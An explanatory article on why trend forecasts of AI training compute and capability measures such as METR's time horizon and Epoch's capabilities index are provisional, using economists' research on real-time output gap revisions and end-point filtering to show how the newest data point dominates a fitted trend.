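# Real-time uncertainty in trend forecasts of AI compute and capability

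## What a trend forecast is and what makes it provisional

A trend forecast fits a line to past measurements and predicts later values by assuming that the line will continue. Much forecasting of artificial intelligence works this way, since several important quantities, such as the computing power that developers use to train a model, have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. Such a forecast is provisional even before later measurements are available to test it, because the line fitted to past measurements can also change.

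In January 2026 the research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published new figures for its time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI model can handle by how long a human expert would need to do it. The horizon doubled every 196 days on a trend line fitted from 2019 onward, every 131 days on one starting in 2023, and every 89 days on one starting in 2024. All three calculations were correct, but the later starting years leave out slower early growth. The choice of starting year changed the forecast date for models managing week-long tasks by most of a year.

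### The straight line and its formulas

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that keeps doubling hugs the bottom for a while and then shoots off the top. Its logarithm climbs in a straight line, which is much easier to fit and to extend. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that equals it: 3 for 8, 4 for 16, 5 for 32. One step up on this scale is one doubling. The log-linear trend is then

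y = a + bt

where t is time (say, in years since the first measurement), y is the base-2 logarithm of the quantity, a is the value of y at t = 0, and b is the slope, in doublings per year.

Suppose a quantity stands at 8 at the start, 32 after one year and 128 after two. The logarithms are 3, 5 and 7, so a = 3 and b = 2. The doubling time is 1/b, which comes to half a year. The milestone date, on which the trend reaches some level of interest, comes from solving the equation for t:

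t* = (M − a)/b

where M is the logarithm of that level. For a level of 1,024, M is 10, and t* = (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 years.

Real measurements scatter around the line, so the forecaster has to choose a and b. The usual method, least squares, is to choose the values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The estimation window is the span of data used in the fit.

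METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Three doublings would bring that to 2,560 minutes, about 43 hours or roughly a working week, and the slope of the trend determines how soon a forecast reaches that point.

| Estimation window starts | Doubling time | Growth per year | Three doublings take | Trend reaches 43 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
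| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 588 days | July 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7× | 393 days | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 267 days | August 2026 |

These dates start from the estimate for one model. A fitted line would pass above or below that point, and the dates would shift accordingly. This error in the level of the line affects the dates differently from an error in its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

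Both findings can hold because multiplying every value in a series by 2.3 adds about 1.2 (the base-2 logarithm of 2.3) to a but does not change b, so the doubling time stays the same. The milestone date, however, moves by about 1.2 doubling times, or a little over five months at 131 days each.

### Four series and their records

Four published series recur in what follows, two about computing power and two about what models can do.

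Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, estimates it for individual models. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Five is 2 to the power 2.32, so b is 2.32 doublings a year and the doubling time is 12/2.32, or 5.2 months.

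The second series, also Epoch's, adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). It tracks additions to the world's stock of computing power but doesn't directly measure how developers use it. Since 2024 the quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa's team at METR, introduced the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take people. METR has a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability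 of success, to the agent's results against human working time. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they get right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. Benchmarks are standard tests, and strong models soon score close to full marks on the easier ones, which are then no longer useful for comparing models over long periods. Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model gains more from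 doing well on a hard benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses no release dates or compute data in this calculation. This matters for forecasting because it means a smooth rise in the index over time is not built in by assumption.

For the ECI, the forecaster skips the logarithm and lets y be the score itself, because a doubling time has no meaning on an arbitrary scale. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) 150 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*), so a score of 300 would not be meaningfully "twice" 150. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record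 of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 202 in (202 − 174)/14 = 2 years from then.

"The highest score" is an example of a frontier series, a sequence of record values that includes only the models or machines that beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI keeps one for the largest AI data center. Google's Papillion site held the record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 passed it in September with 100,000 and reached 200,000 in February 2025. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle took the record in June 2025 with 300,000.

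A frontier series cannot fall, and long gaps between records are normal. The series also depends on which models have been measured. In early September 2026, METR's page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, any of which might have set a record. Some trends don't use strict records. Epoch fits its training compute trend to the top five models, and the chip series sums all sales.

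The data center series also shows how a trend estimate can change as records are added. Capacity grew 3.75-fold in the 316 days between the first and fourth of those records, which is a doubling every five and a half months. Epoch's figure for the whole series, including later records, is a doubling every seven months.

### Vintages and revisions

A real-time estimate for a date uses only the data available at that date, so a real-time estimate for June 2025 uses only the records up to June 2025. The final estimate is made later for the same date and includes the data that followed, though next year's data may change it again. A revision is a later estimate minus an earlier estimate of the same quantity.

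Computing a revision requires both the old data and the new. A dataset as it stood on a given date is called a vintage. METR has published two vintages of its horizons, the original and one from January 2026. The doubling time since 2024 is 109 days in the original and 89 days in the newer one, so the revision is −20 days.

The condition that both estimates concern the same quantity is easy to break. On 9 January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in a headline that computing capacity was doubling every seven months. By 29 October, Epoch AI put the doubling time at nine months. But the January estimate covered sales since 2022, as Emberson noted in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, while the October one starts in 2024. The earlier period included the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Some of the two-month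 difference may be a true revision, but we cannot tell how much from the headlines alone.

Revisions have three causes.

New observations are the most familiar reason a forecast is provisional. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. METR later estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

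Corrections can also change old observations. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a technique that limits extreme values in a statistical fit. The fix changed the published horizons even though the models were the same.

The remaining cause is a change of method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends the new model because its uncertainty estimates are better justified. In September, Epoch had published a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the old method. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is eight points higher, but the difference shouldn't be read as progress because the method changed between the two scores.

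A new method can change what a trend means as well as its numbers. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On this analysis, the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. If Fithian is right, a constant doubling time has not meant a constant rate of improvement.

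In practice the causes occur together. METR's January 2026 release added 73 tasks, which changed what METR was measuring, and corrected the descriptions or human time estimates of 53 existing ones.

### Where the trend is, and whether it will go on

Revisions change estimates of the trend's past and present values. A forecaster can be wrong about where the trend stands today, or right about that but wrong about next year because growth speeds up or stops. Better measurement reduces only the uncertainty about today.

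Claude Opus 4.6 shows that even a model's present time horizon can be uncertain. Its estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's trend of one doubling every 131 days. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to fix an upper limit. For that reason, Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, could not say whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would reduce this uncertainty, which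 does not depend on any assumption about the future.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

A trend forecast assumes a shape for the curve. METR fits an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, because it matched time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. It saw no slowdown in the data, but noted that when only the early part of a logistic curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit to past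 horizons is therefore weak evidence against a future ceiling.

For training compute, the drivers give a more definite reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Epoch AI finds that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. On current trends, developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and the other trends continued, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to about six and a half. A better fit to the historical data would not reveal this slowdown, because the data end before the limit is reached. The slowdown is not certain, because developers could respond by adding chips faster, which would keep compute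 on its earlier trend.

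## Why a fitted trend is least reliable at its newest end

A trend estimate at the newest end of a series has no later observations to draw on, so it has a larger error and changes more as new data arrive. This end-point problem affects forecasters more than historians, because an extrapolation starts at the newest end and carries any error there forward.

### Looking one way and looking both ways

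A filter turns a noisy series into a trend estimate by taking a weighted sum of the measurements. The simplest is a moving average. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity rises by exactly 1 a month, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in months 1 to 5. A two-sided filter estimates the trend in month 3 by averaging all five values, which correctly gives 3. To estimate month 5, the same filter would need values for months 6 and 7, which haven't happened yet. A one-sided filter uses only current and past values, in this case months 1 to 5. Their average is still 3, but the trend has reached 5, so the estimate is two months out of date. For any steadily rising trend, the average of n equally spaced points equals the trend's value (n − 1)/2 steps before the last point.

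Fitting a straight line removes this lag, since the forecaster can read the line's height at month 5 instead of in the middle, but the result is more sensitive to noise. In the average, each of the five points has a weight of 0.2. In the line's height at month 5, the newest point has a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.4, and the oldest −0.2. The negative weight means that raising the oldest point lowers the line at month 5. If the measurements have independent errors of the same size, the line's height at month 5 has three times the variance of the average.

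### The weight of the last point

The general formula comes from least squares. Number the points from 1 to n and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the middle position. The slope of the fitted line is

b = Σ (i − m) yᵢ / S, where S = Σ (i − m)² = n(n² − 1)/12

and the line's height at position k is the mean of all the y values plus b(k − m). Point j enters the mean with a weight of 1/n and the slope with a weight of (j − m)/S. Its weight on the height at k is therefore

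1/n + (k − m)(j − m)/S

In the middle, where k = m, the second term vanishes and every point counts for 1/n. For the last point's weight on the height at the end, set both k and j to n. Since n − m = (n − 1)/2, the weight becomes

1/n + 3(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) = (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1))

In a straight-line fit to ten evenly spaced points, the leverage of the newest point is 38/110, or 0.35, against 0.10 in the middle. The variance of the fitted height is proportional to leverage, so the standard error at the end is about 1.9 times as large as in the middle. More data shrinks both errors, but the ratio between them approaches 2 in a long series.

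Raising the last point by d also raises the slope b by (n − m)d/S, which simplifies to 6d/(n(n + 1)) per step.

Suppose a forecaster fits a trend to ten models released two months apart and gets a doubling time of 4.0 months, or half a doubling per two-month step. If the tenth model had been one doubling higher, the slope would rise by 6/110, or 0.055, to 0.555 doublings per step, and the doubling time would fall to 2/0.555, or about 3.6 months. The fitted line would be 0.35 of a doubling higher at the tenth model. The forecast for one year (six steps) later would rise by 0.35 + 6 × 0.055, or 0.67 of a doubling, which is nearly 60% more in the original units.

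METR's estimate for a new model could plausibly be off by one doubling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 1.2 doublings below METR's estimate to 2.5 above it. If the tenth model in the example had that interval, its measurement error alone would allow doubling times from about 3.2 to 4.6 months.

### Curves make it worse

A forecaster who suspects a trend is bending may want to fit a curve instead of a line, but each extra degree of freedom increases the newest point's weight in the fitted end value. For ten equally spaced points, the newest point's weights are as follows.

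| Shape fitted to ten points | Weight of the last point on the fitted end value |
|---|---|
| Constant (an average) | 0.10 |
| Straight line | 0.35 |
| Parabola | 0.62 |
| Cubic | 0.82 |

When the trend is a cubic, its value at the newest date is little more than the newest measurement. Statistical agencies have long faced this problem because their seasonal adjustment programs use the Henderson filter, which fits a cubic to a moving stretch of data. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (Proietti and Luati, 2008) shows the effect on monthly US housing starts from 1959 to October 2007. The two-sided version of the filter used 21 months at a time, ten on either side of the month being estimated, so it could not produce estimates for the last ten months. Those were the months analysts cared about, since housing starts had peaked at the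 end of 2005 and then fallen steeply. The one-sided version, fitted to the current month and the ten before it, gave the newest point a weight close to 1. Its estimates followed the raw data closely and suggested many turning points that later disappeared.

Proietti and Luati also proved that fitting a polynomial to the available points gives the same end value as forecasting the missing future points with that polynomial and then applying the two-sided filter to the lengthened series. A trend estimate for today therefore contains a forecast, and the estimate changes when the real observations differ from that forecast. To reduce these revisions, they used a simpler shape for the unseen months than for the observed ones, accepting some bias in return for less variance. The resulting housing estimates were steadier and closer to the final ones.

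### The economists' test

Macroeconomists have the best evidence on how large these revisions get, because they have kept old versions of their data. Their evidence concerns the output gap, the percentage difference between real GDP (a country's output adjusted for inflation) and its trend. Central banks want to know the current gap when they set interest rates, so they need a one-sided estimate.

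The standard test is by Orphanides and van Norden. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001; journal version 2002) compares eight ways of separating trend from cycle, using the vintages of quarterly US data available from 1965 to 1997. Three fit a fixed curve in time: a straight line, a parabola, and a line with one break at the end of 1973, when growth slowed. The fourth, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, draws a smooth trend that may bend. The other four are statistical models that treat trend and cycle as unobserved quantities. In the Watson model, the trend takes random steps around a constant average growth rate, while in the Harvey-Clark model the growth rate itself drifts. The Kuttner model adds information from inflation to the Watson model, and the Gerlach-Smets model adds it to the Harvey-Clark model.

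For each quarter and method, they computed three estimates. The real-time estimate used the data available in that quarter, and the final estimate used the data as they stood in early 2000. The intermediate estimate, a pseudo-real-time test, used the 2000 data cut off at that quarter. The real-time and intermediate estimates use data from the same quarters, so they differ only because statisticians had revised the figures. The intermediate and final estimates differ because the final one also uses data from later quarters.

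The table gives results for 1966 to 1997 in percentage points of output. The revisions are root mean squares, averages that ignore sign and give large values more weight.

| Method | Standard deviation of final gap | Total revision | Revision from corrected data | Quarters in which real-time and final gap had opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Line with 1973 break | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
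| Parabola | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap from trend. In real time, the straight-line method was about as accurate as a coin toss at determining whether the economy was above or below trend.

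Better data would have helped only a little. For the three fixed curves and the Hodrick-Prescott filter, later observations alone produced revisions 85% to 90% as large as the total. The Gerlach-Smets model is the exception, because small changes in the data shifted its parameter estimates a lot. The inflation data did not make either model more reliable, although in principle they carry extra information about the gap.

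The revisions were also persistent, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. An estimate that was too low in one quarter was therefore very probably too low in the next, and averaging estimates over a few months would not have cancelled the errors.

The revisions were also largest around peaks of the business cycle. In the three quarters around each peak, every method underestimated the gap in real time, and all but the line with a break did so by more than 1.5 points on average. The Hodrick-Prescott filter's average revision was 0.30 over the whole period and 2.38 around peaks. This happens for the same reason as in the ten-model example. Near the top of a boom, a flexible trend follows the newest high values upward and so counts part of the boom as trend.

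The straight line went wrong for a different reason. Growth slowed after 1973, and a line through the earlier data kept predicting the old rate. Its real-time gap averaged −3.45, which would mean an economy in nearly permanent slump, while its final gap averaged +1.30. The line with a break avoided most of this error, and its average revision was close to zero. But the researchers supplied the date of the break and let the method use it from 1977 on, so its record depends on the assumption that economists recognized the slowdown within about three years.

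Orphanides and van Norden also checked the stated uncertainty of the four statistical models by comparing the revisions with the models' standard errors. The Watson and Kuttner models assume a constant long-run growth rate. Revisions were 2.79 in the Watson model, against an average standard error of 1.88, and 3.98 in the Kuttner model, against 1.32. In the Harvey-Clark model, which lets growth drift, the two figures nearly matched, at 1.82 and 1.75. An interval that assumes a constant slope will be too narrow if the slope changes.

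These numbers are a lower bound on the real-time error, because the final estimate is also an estimate. Estimates that involve judgment have large revisions too. The Federal Reserve staff's gap estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had revisions of 2.84 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.44 for the gap.

### The same test in the euro area

Marcellino and Musso (2010), in *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap*, repeated the exercise with euro-area vintages, mostly for 2002 to 2006, and included official estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD and the European Commission. Data corrections again played a minor part, smaller than in the United States, and real-time and final GDP growth had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between real-time and final gaps was only 0.05 for the Hodrick-Prescott filter and −0.07 for the similar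 band-pass filter, even though Marcellino and Musso had lengthened each vintage with a simple statistical forecast to soften the end-point problem. The IMF's real-time estimates had the same sign as its later ones in only 62% of cases.

Over the same five years and with the same filters, the US correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A filter's performance in one economy was therefore a poor guide to its performance in another. Five years is a short test, and the "final" data date from mid-2007, before the newest quarters had been fully revised.

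Averaging several methods did not help much either. Averaging often improves forecasts because separate errors partly cancel, but the euro-area methods all used much the same data and their gaps moved together. Using an indicator of the cycle that is not revised afterwards helped more than combining many filters of GDP. One model tied the gap to capacity utilization, a survey measure of how much of their capacity manufacturers are using, and its real-time and final gaps had a correlation of 0.96.

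### The Hodrick-Prescott filter and its critics

The Hodrick-Prescott filter is the most popular of these methods and the most disputed. It chooses the trend values g that minimize

Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalizes distance from the data, and the second penalizes changes in the slope of the trend. λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 the trend is the data, and as λ grows without limit the trend becomes a straight line. For quarterly data almost everyone uses 1,600. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott chose this value because they judged a 5% deviation from trend and a change of one-eighth of a percentage point in quarterly growth to be both moderately large. The ratio of the two is 40, and λ is the square of that ratio, 1,600.

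In the middle of a long series, the trend at each date is a weighted average of data from about five years on either side. At the newest end, the later half of that data doesn't exist yet, so the weights shift onto the most recent data. As new quarters arrive, the weights change again, and so does the trend for past dates.

Hamilton's *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2016, published in a journal in 2018) compares two-sided and one-sided trends in US stock prices. The two-sided trend, which uses later data, was nearly flat through the 2000s, so the booms and crashes all looked temporary. The one-sided trend, which uses only the data available at the time, rose in the expansions and fell in the recessions. An observer in early 2009 could not have known that prices would soon recover, and would have taken much of the crash to be permanent.

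Hamilton also objected that the filter can create cycles that aren't in the data. Stock prices, for example, are close to a random walk, a series whose next change can't be predicted from its past. Applying the filter to a random walk produces a "cycle" with strong, predictable waves. His other objection concerned λ, which can be estimated from the data under the one set of assumptions that makes the filter the best possible estimator. Hamilton did this for a range of economic series and got values around 1, at which the trend barely differs from the raw series.

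The proposed replacement is an ordinary regression. It predicts each value from a constant and the four most recent values known eight quarters earlier:

yₜ₊₈ = β₀ + β₁yₜ + β₂yₜ₋₁ + β₃yₜ₋₂ + β₄yₜ₋₃ + vₜ₊₈

The regression's prediction is the trend, and its error v is the cycle. For a random walk, the cycle reduces to the change over two years. New data hardly revise the estimates, because the regression uses future values only to estimate its coefficients.

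Hodrick (2020) replied with simulations, where the true trend is known. *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* used artificial series that resembled US GDP from 1947 to 2019. Hamilton's regression came closer to the true trend when the series was simple, such as a random walk. The Hodrick-Prescott filter came closer when the growth rate drifted slowly and there was a distinct cycle. So the choice depends on what one believes about the series beforehand. Hodrick also pointed out that the original paper on the filter had called the probability model behind λ = 1,600 false and had offered it only as a guide to a sensible value.

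Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton's paper of the same name, argued that Hamilton's objections also apply to his own method. Hamilton's method also creates waves in a random walk, because two-year changes measured one quarter apart share seven of their eight quarterly shocks and so have a correlation of 7/8. In real stock prices and consumption, the cycles from Hamilton's method were more persistent than those from the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The eight-quarter horizon is a matter of judgment, just as λ is. The trend always lags by two years, so it did not show the fall in stock prices in 2008 and 2009 until two years afterwards.

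Kamber, Morley and Wong (2024) found that real-time Hodrick-Prescott gaps were highly unreliable in the years just before the pandemic. Hamilton's method produced a spurious spike exactly two years after the pandemic began, when the collapse of 2020 became the base for comparison.

Later work has mostly modified the two filters. Quast and Wolters (2022), in *Reliable Real-Time Output Gap Estimates Based on a Modified Hamilton Filter*, noted that the eight-quarter forecast error exaggerates cycles of medium length and understates short ones. They averaged the errors from forecasts made 4 to 12 quarters ahead, which gave a smoother trend with the same small revisions. Porcellotti (2024), in *Real-time Reliable Output Gap Estimates based on a Forecast Augmented Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, kept the Hodrick-Prescott filter but extended each data vintage with professional forecasters' predictions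 for the current quarter and the next four. This greatly reduced revisions. The resulting gaps were slightly better than Hamilton's at forecasting and closer to the official estimates, though Hamilton's still had the smallest revisions.

Porcellotti's result applies the equivalence between end-point estimates and forecasts. Because the filter already relies on forecasts at the end of the data, better forecasts improve the trend. The result also shows why small revisions can't be the only standard, since a forecaster who never updated would have none. Hamilton's trend changes little partly because it is two years old by design.

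### A trend whose slope can drift

Most of these filters have a statistical model behind them, and the model makes it possible to calculate how much worse the newest estimate is. The local linear trend model has three equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

Here μ is the true level of the trend, b is its slope, and ε is measurement noise. The level rises by the slope each period plus a random shock η, and the slope shifts by a random shock ζ. If η and ζ are always zero, the model is a straight line plus noise. If only η is always zero, the model gives the Hodrick-Prescott filter, with λ equal to the variance of ε divided by the variance of ζ. The Harvey-Clark model replaces the noise with a cycle that fades gradually.

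An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the trend's level and slope from past and present data. At each date it predicts the next observation, then adjusts its estimates by a fraction of the prediction error. The fraction is large when the trend is volatile and small when the measurements are noisy. The resulting filtered estimate is one-sided. The Kalman smoother then works backward through the data, using later observations to correct each estimate, and produces the two-sided smoothed estimate.

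The filtered estimate must have more variance. Its error is the sum of the later revision and whatever error remains after smoothing. Those two parts are uncorrelated, because the smoothed estimate has already used all the data. If the revision could predict the remaining error, the smoother would have been able to do better. The variances therefore add up:

filtered error variance = revision variance + smoothed error variance

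In the simplest case, the trend has no slope, and the level shocks and measurement noise each have a variance of 1. In a long series, the error variance is then 0.62 for the filtered estimate and 0.45 for the smoothed estimate, so the revision has a variance of 0.17.

Orphanides and van Norden used this identity for their standard errors, and found the same effect in real data with the Harvey-Clark model. With the model's parameters held fixed, moving from filtered to smoothed estimates produced revisions of 1.44 points, compared with 0.66 from corrected data and 0.37 from re-estimated parameters.

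The variance of ζ, which determines how quickly the slope can drift, is hard to estimate. Hodrick fitted a model of this kind to about seventy years of US GDP. The estimated typical quarterly shock to the growth rate was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.016, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Yet the estimated growth rate fell from almost 0.95% a quarter in the 1950s to 0.53% after the 2008 financial crisis. Hodrick then simulated 5,000 series of 289 quarters from the model and ran a standard test for whether the growth rate drifts. The test rejected drift in all of them, even though the model included it. A slope can therefore change by nearly half over a few decades while quarterly changes give almost no statistical evidence of drift.

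### What carries over to AI

The same algebra applies to AI series, but the last point has more weight because the series are short. In a line fitted through 128 quarters, the number in the US test, the last point has a weight of 0.03 on the end value. With 20 models the weight is 0.19, and with 10 it is 0.35. Irregular release dates can increase it further. If nine models come two months apart and a tenth follows eight months later, the tenth has a weight of 0.54. A frontier series is also biased upward, because a model whose score came out too high is more likely to set a record than one whose score came out too low.

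The comparison also shows that noise in the newest quarter was not the only source of the economists' large revisions. That quarter had a weight of only 0.03 in the straight-line fit, so its noise can hardly have moved the line, yet the straight line had the largest revisions of all. It failed because the growth rate changed. AI forecasters with 10 to 20 data points have to worry about both noise and slope changes, which are hard to tell apart in a series that short.

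Economists also had a different target: they wanted the gap between the newest value and its trend, while a forecaster of AI progress mainly needs the slope. A constant slope has no end-point problem of its own, although the newest measurement still affects the estimate. If the slope can change, the problem returns, because a line fitted to equally spaced points on a steadily bending curve has the slope that the curve had in the middle of the window. With ten models two months apart, the fitted doubling time is nine months out of date. Using only the newest five models cuts the lag to four months but makes the standard error of the slope nearly three times as large, which is the basic trade-off in choosing an estimation window.

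An estimate of the slope at a past date can use later releases as well as earlier ones. If a forecaster assumes the slope stays roughly constant for nine releases in either direction, the fit can use 19 points for a date in the middle of the series but only 10 for the newest date. The standard error of the slope is then 2.6 times as large at the newest date as in the middle.

The size of the economists' revisions does not carry over directly to AI trends. An output gap is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in the trend can reverse its sign. AI series grow very fast relative to their noise. In the ten-model example, an error of a whole doubling in the newest model changed the doubling time by only 10%, and the trend was clearly rising either way. But the claim that recent models have moved above the long-run trend is about a gap, as are most claims of acceleration,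 so the economists' record of wrong signs is a fair warning for both.

An error in the newest point also distorts later estimates. Suppose the tenth model's score in the example was one doubling too high, and later models fall exactly on the old trend. The fitted doubling time drops from 4.0 to 3.6 months when the tenth model appears, then rises to 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 as three more models arrive over the next six months. A reader following these updates would see a sudden acceleration and then a steady slowdown, although the underlying trend never changed.

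The economists' warnings apply to AI trends more readily than their tools do. Hamilton's regression estimates five coefficients from a run of regular observations, and the usual Hodrick-Prescott filter also needs evenly spaced data. The local linear trend model can handle irregular dates, because the Kalman filter can predict across a gap of any length, widening its uncertainty accordingly. But it still needs a value for how quickly the slope drifts, and 289 quarters of GDP were barely enough to estimate one. With 15 models, the forecaster has to choose that value by judgment. A formal test for a break in the trend is limited by the same shortage of data.

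## Keeping track of late, noisy and revised data

The newest point in a series has the most influence on where a fitted line ends, and in AI capability data it is often the worst measured. A model's score is published weeks after the model is released, if at all. The score tends to have a wide uncertainty interval, and later corrections change it. METR's time horizon estimates have all of these problems, and METR has published enough for outsiders to trace each one.

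### How METR estimates one horizon

METR's current set has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For each model, METR (2026) fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and METR has to estimate h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and β = 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. With β = 0.5, those figures become 67% and 41%.

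METR picks the h and β that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as four tasks.

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It draws families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has, with repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the set, but it cannot show how a model would do on tasks longer than any in the set.

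### Too few hard tasks

Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires both shorter and longer tasks. The table shows what happens to the estimates as models approach the end of the task set. The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026, and the last is its March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
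|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The curve for Opus 4.6 explains the last row. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, which implies a shallow slope (β of about 0.6). The curve still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. Almost all the data therefore describe the part of the curve near or above 50%, and little constrains its shape at longer task lengths.

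A shallow curve also turns small errors in the success rate into large errors in the horizon. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the same β would give a horizon of 24 hours. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a success rate measured on 31 independent tasks has a standard error of about nine percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks would add little precision. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

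METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20.

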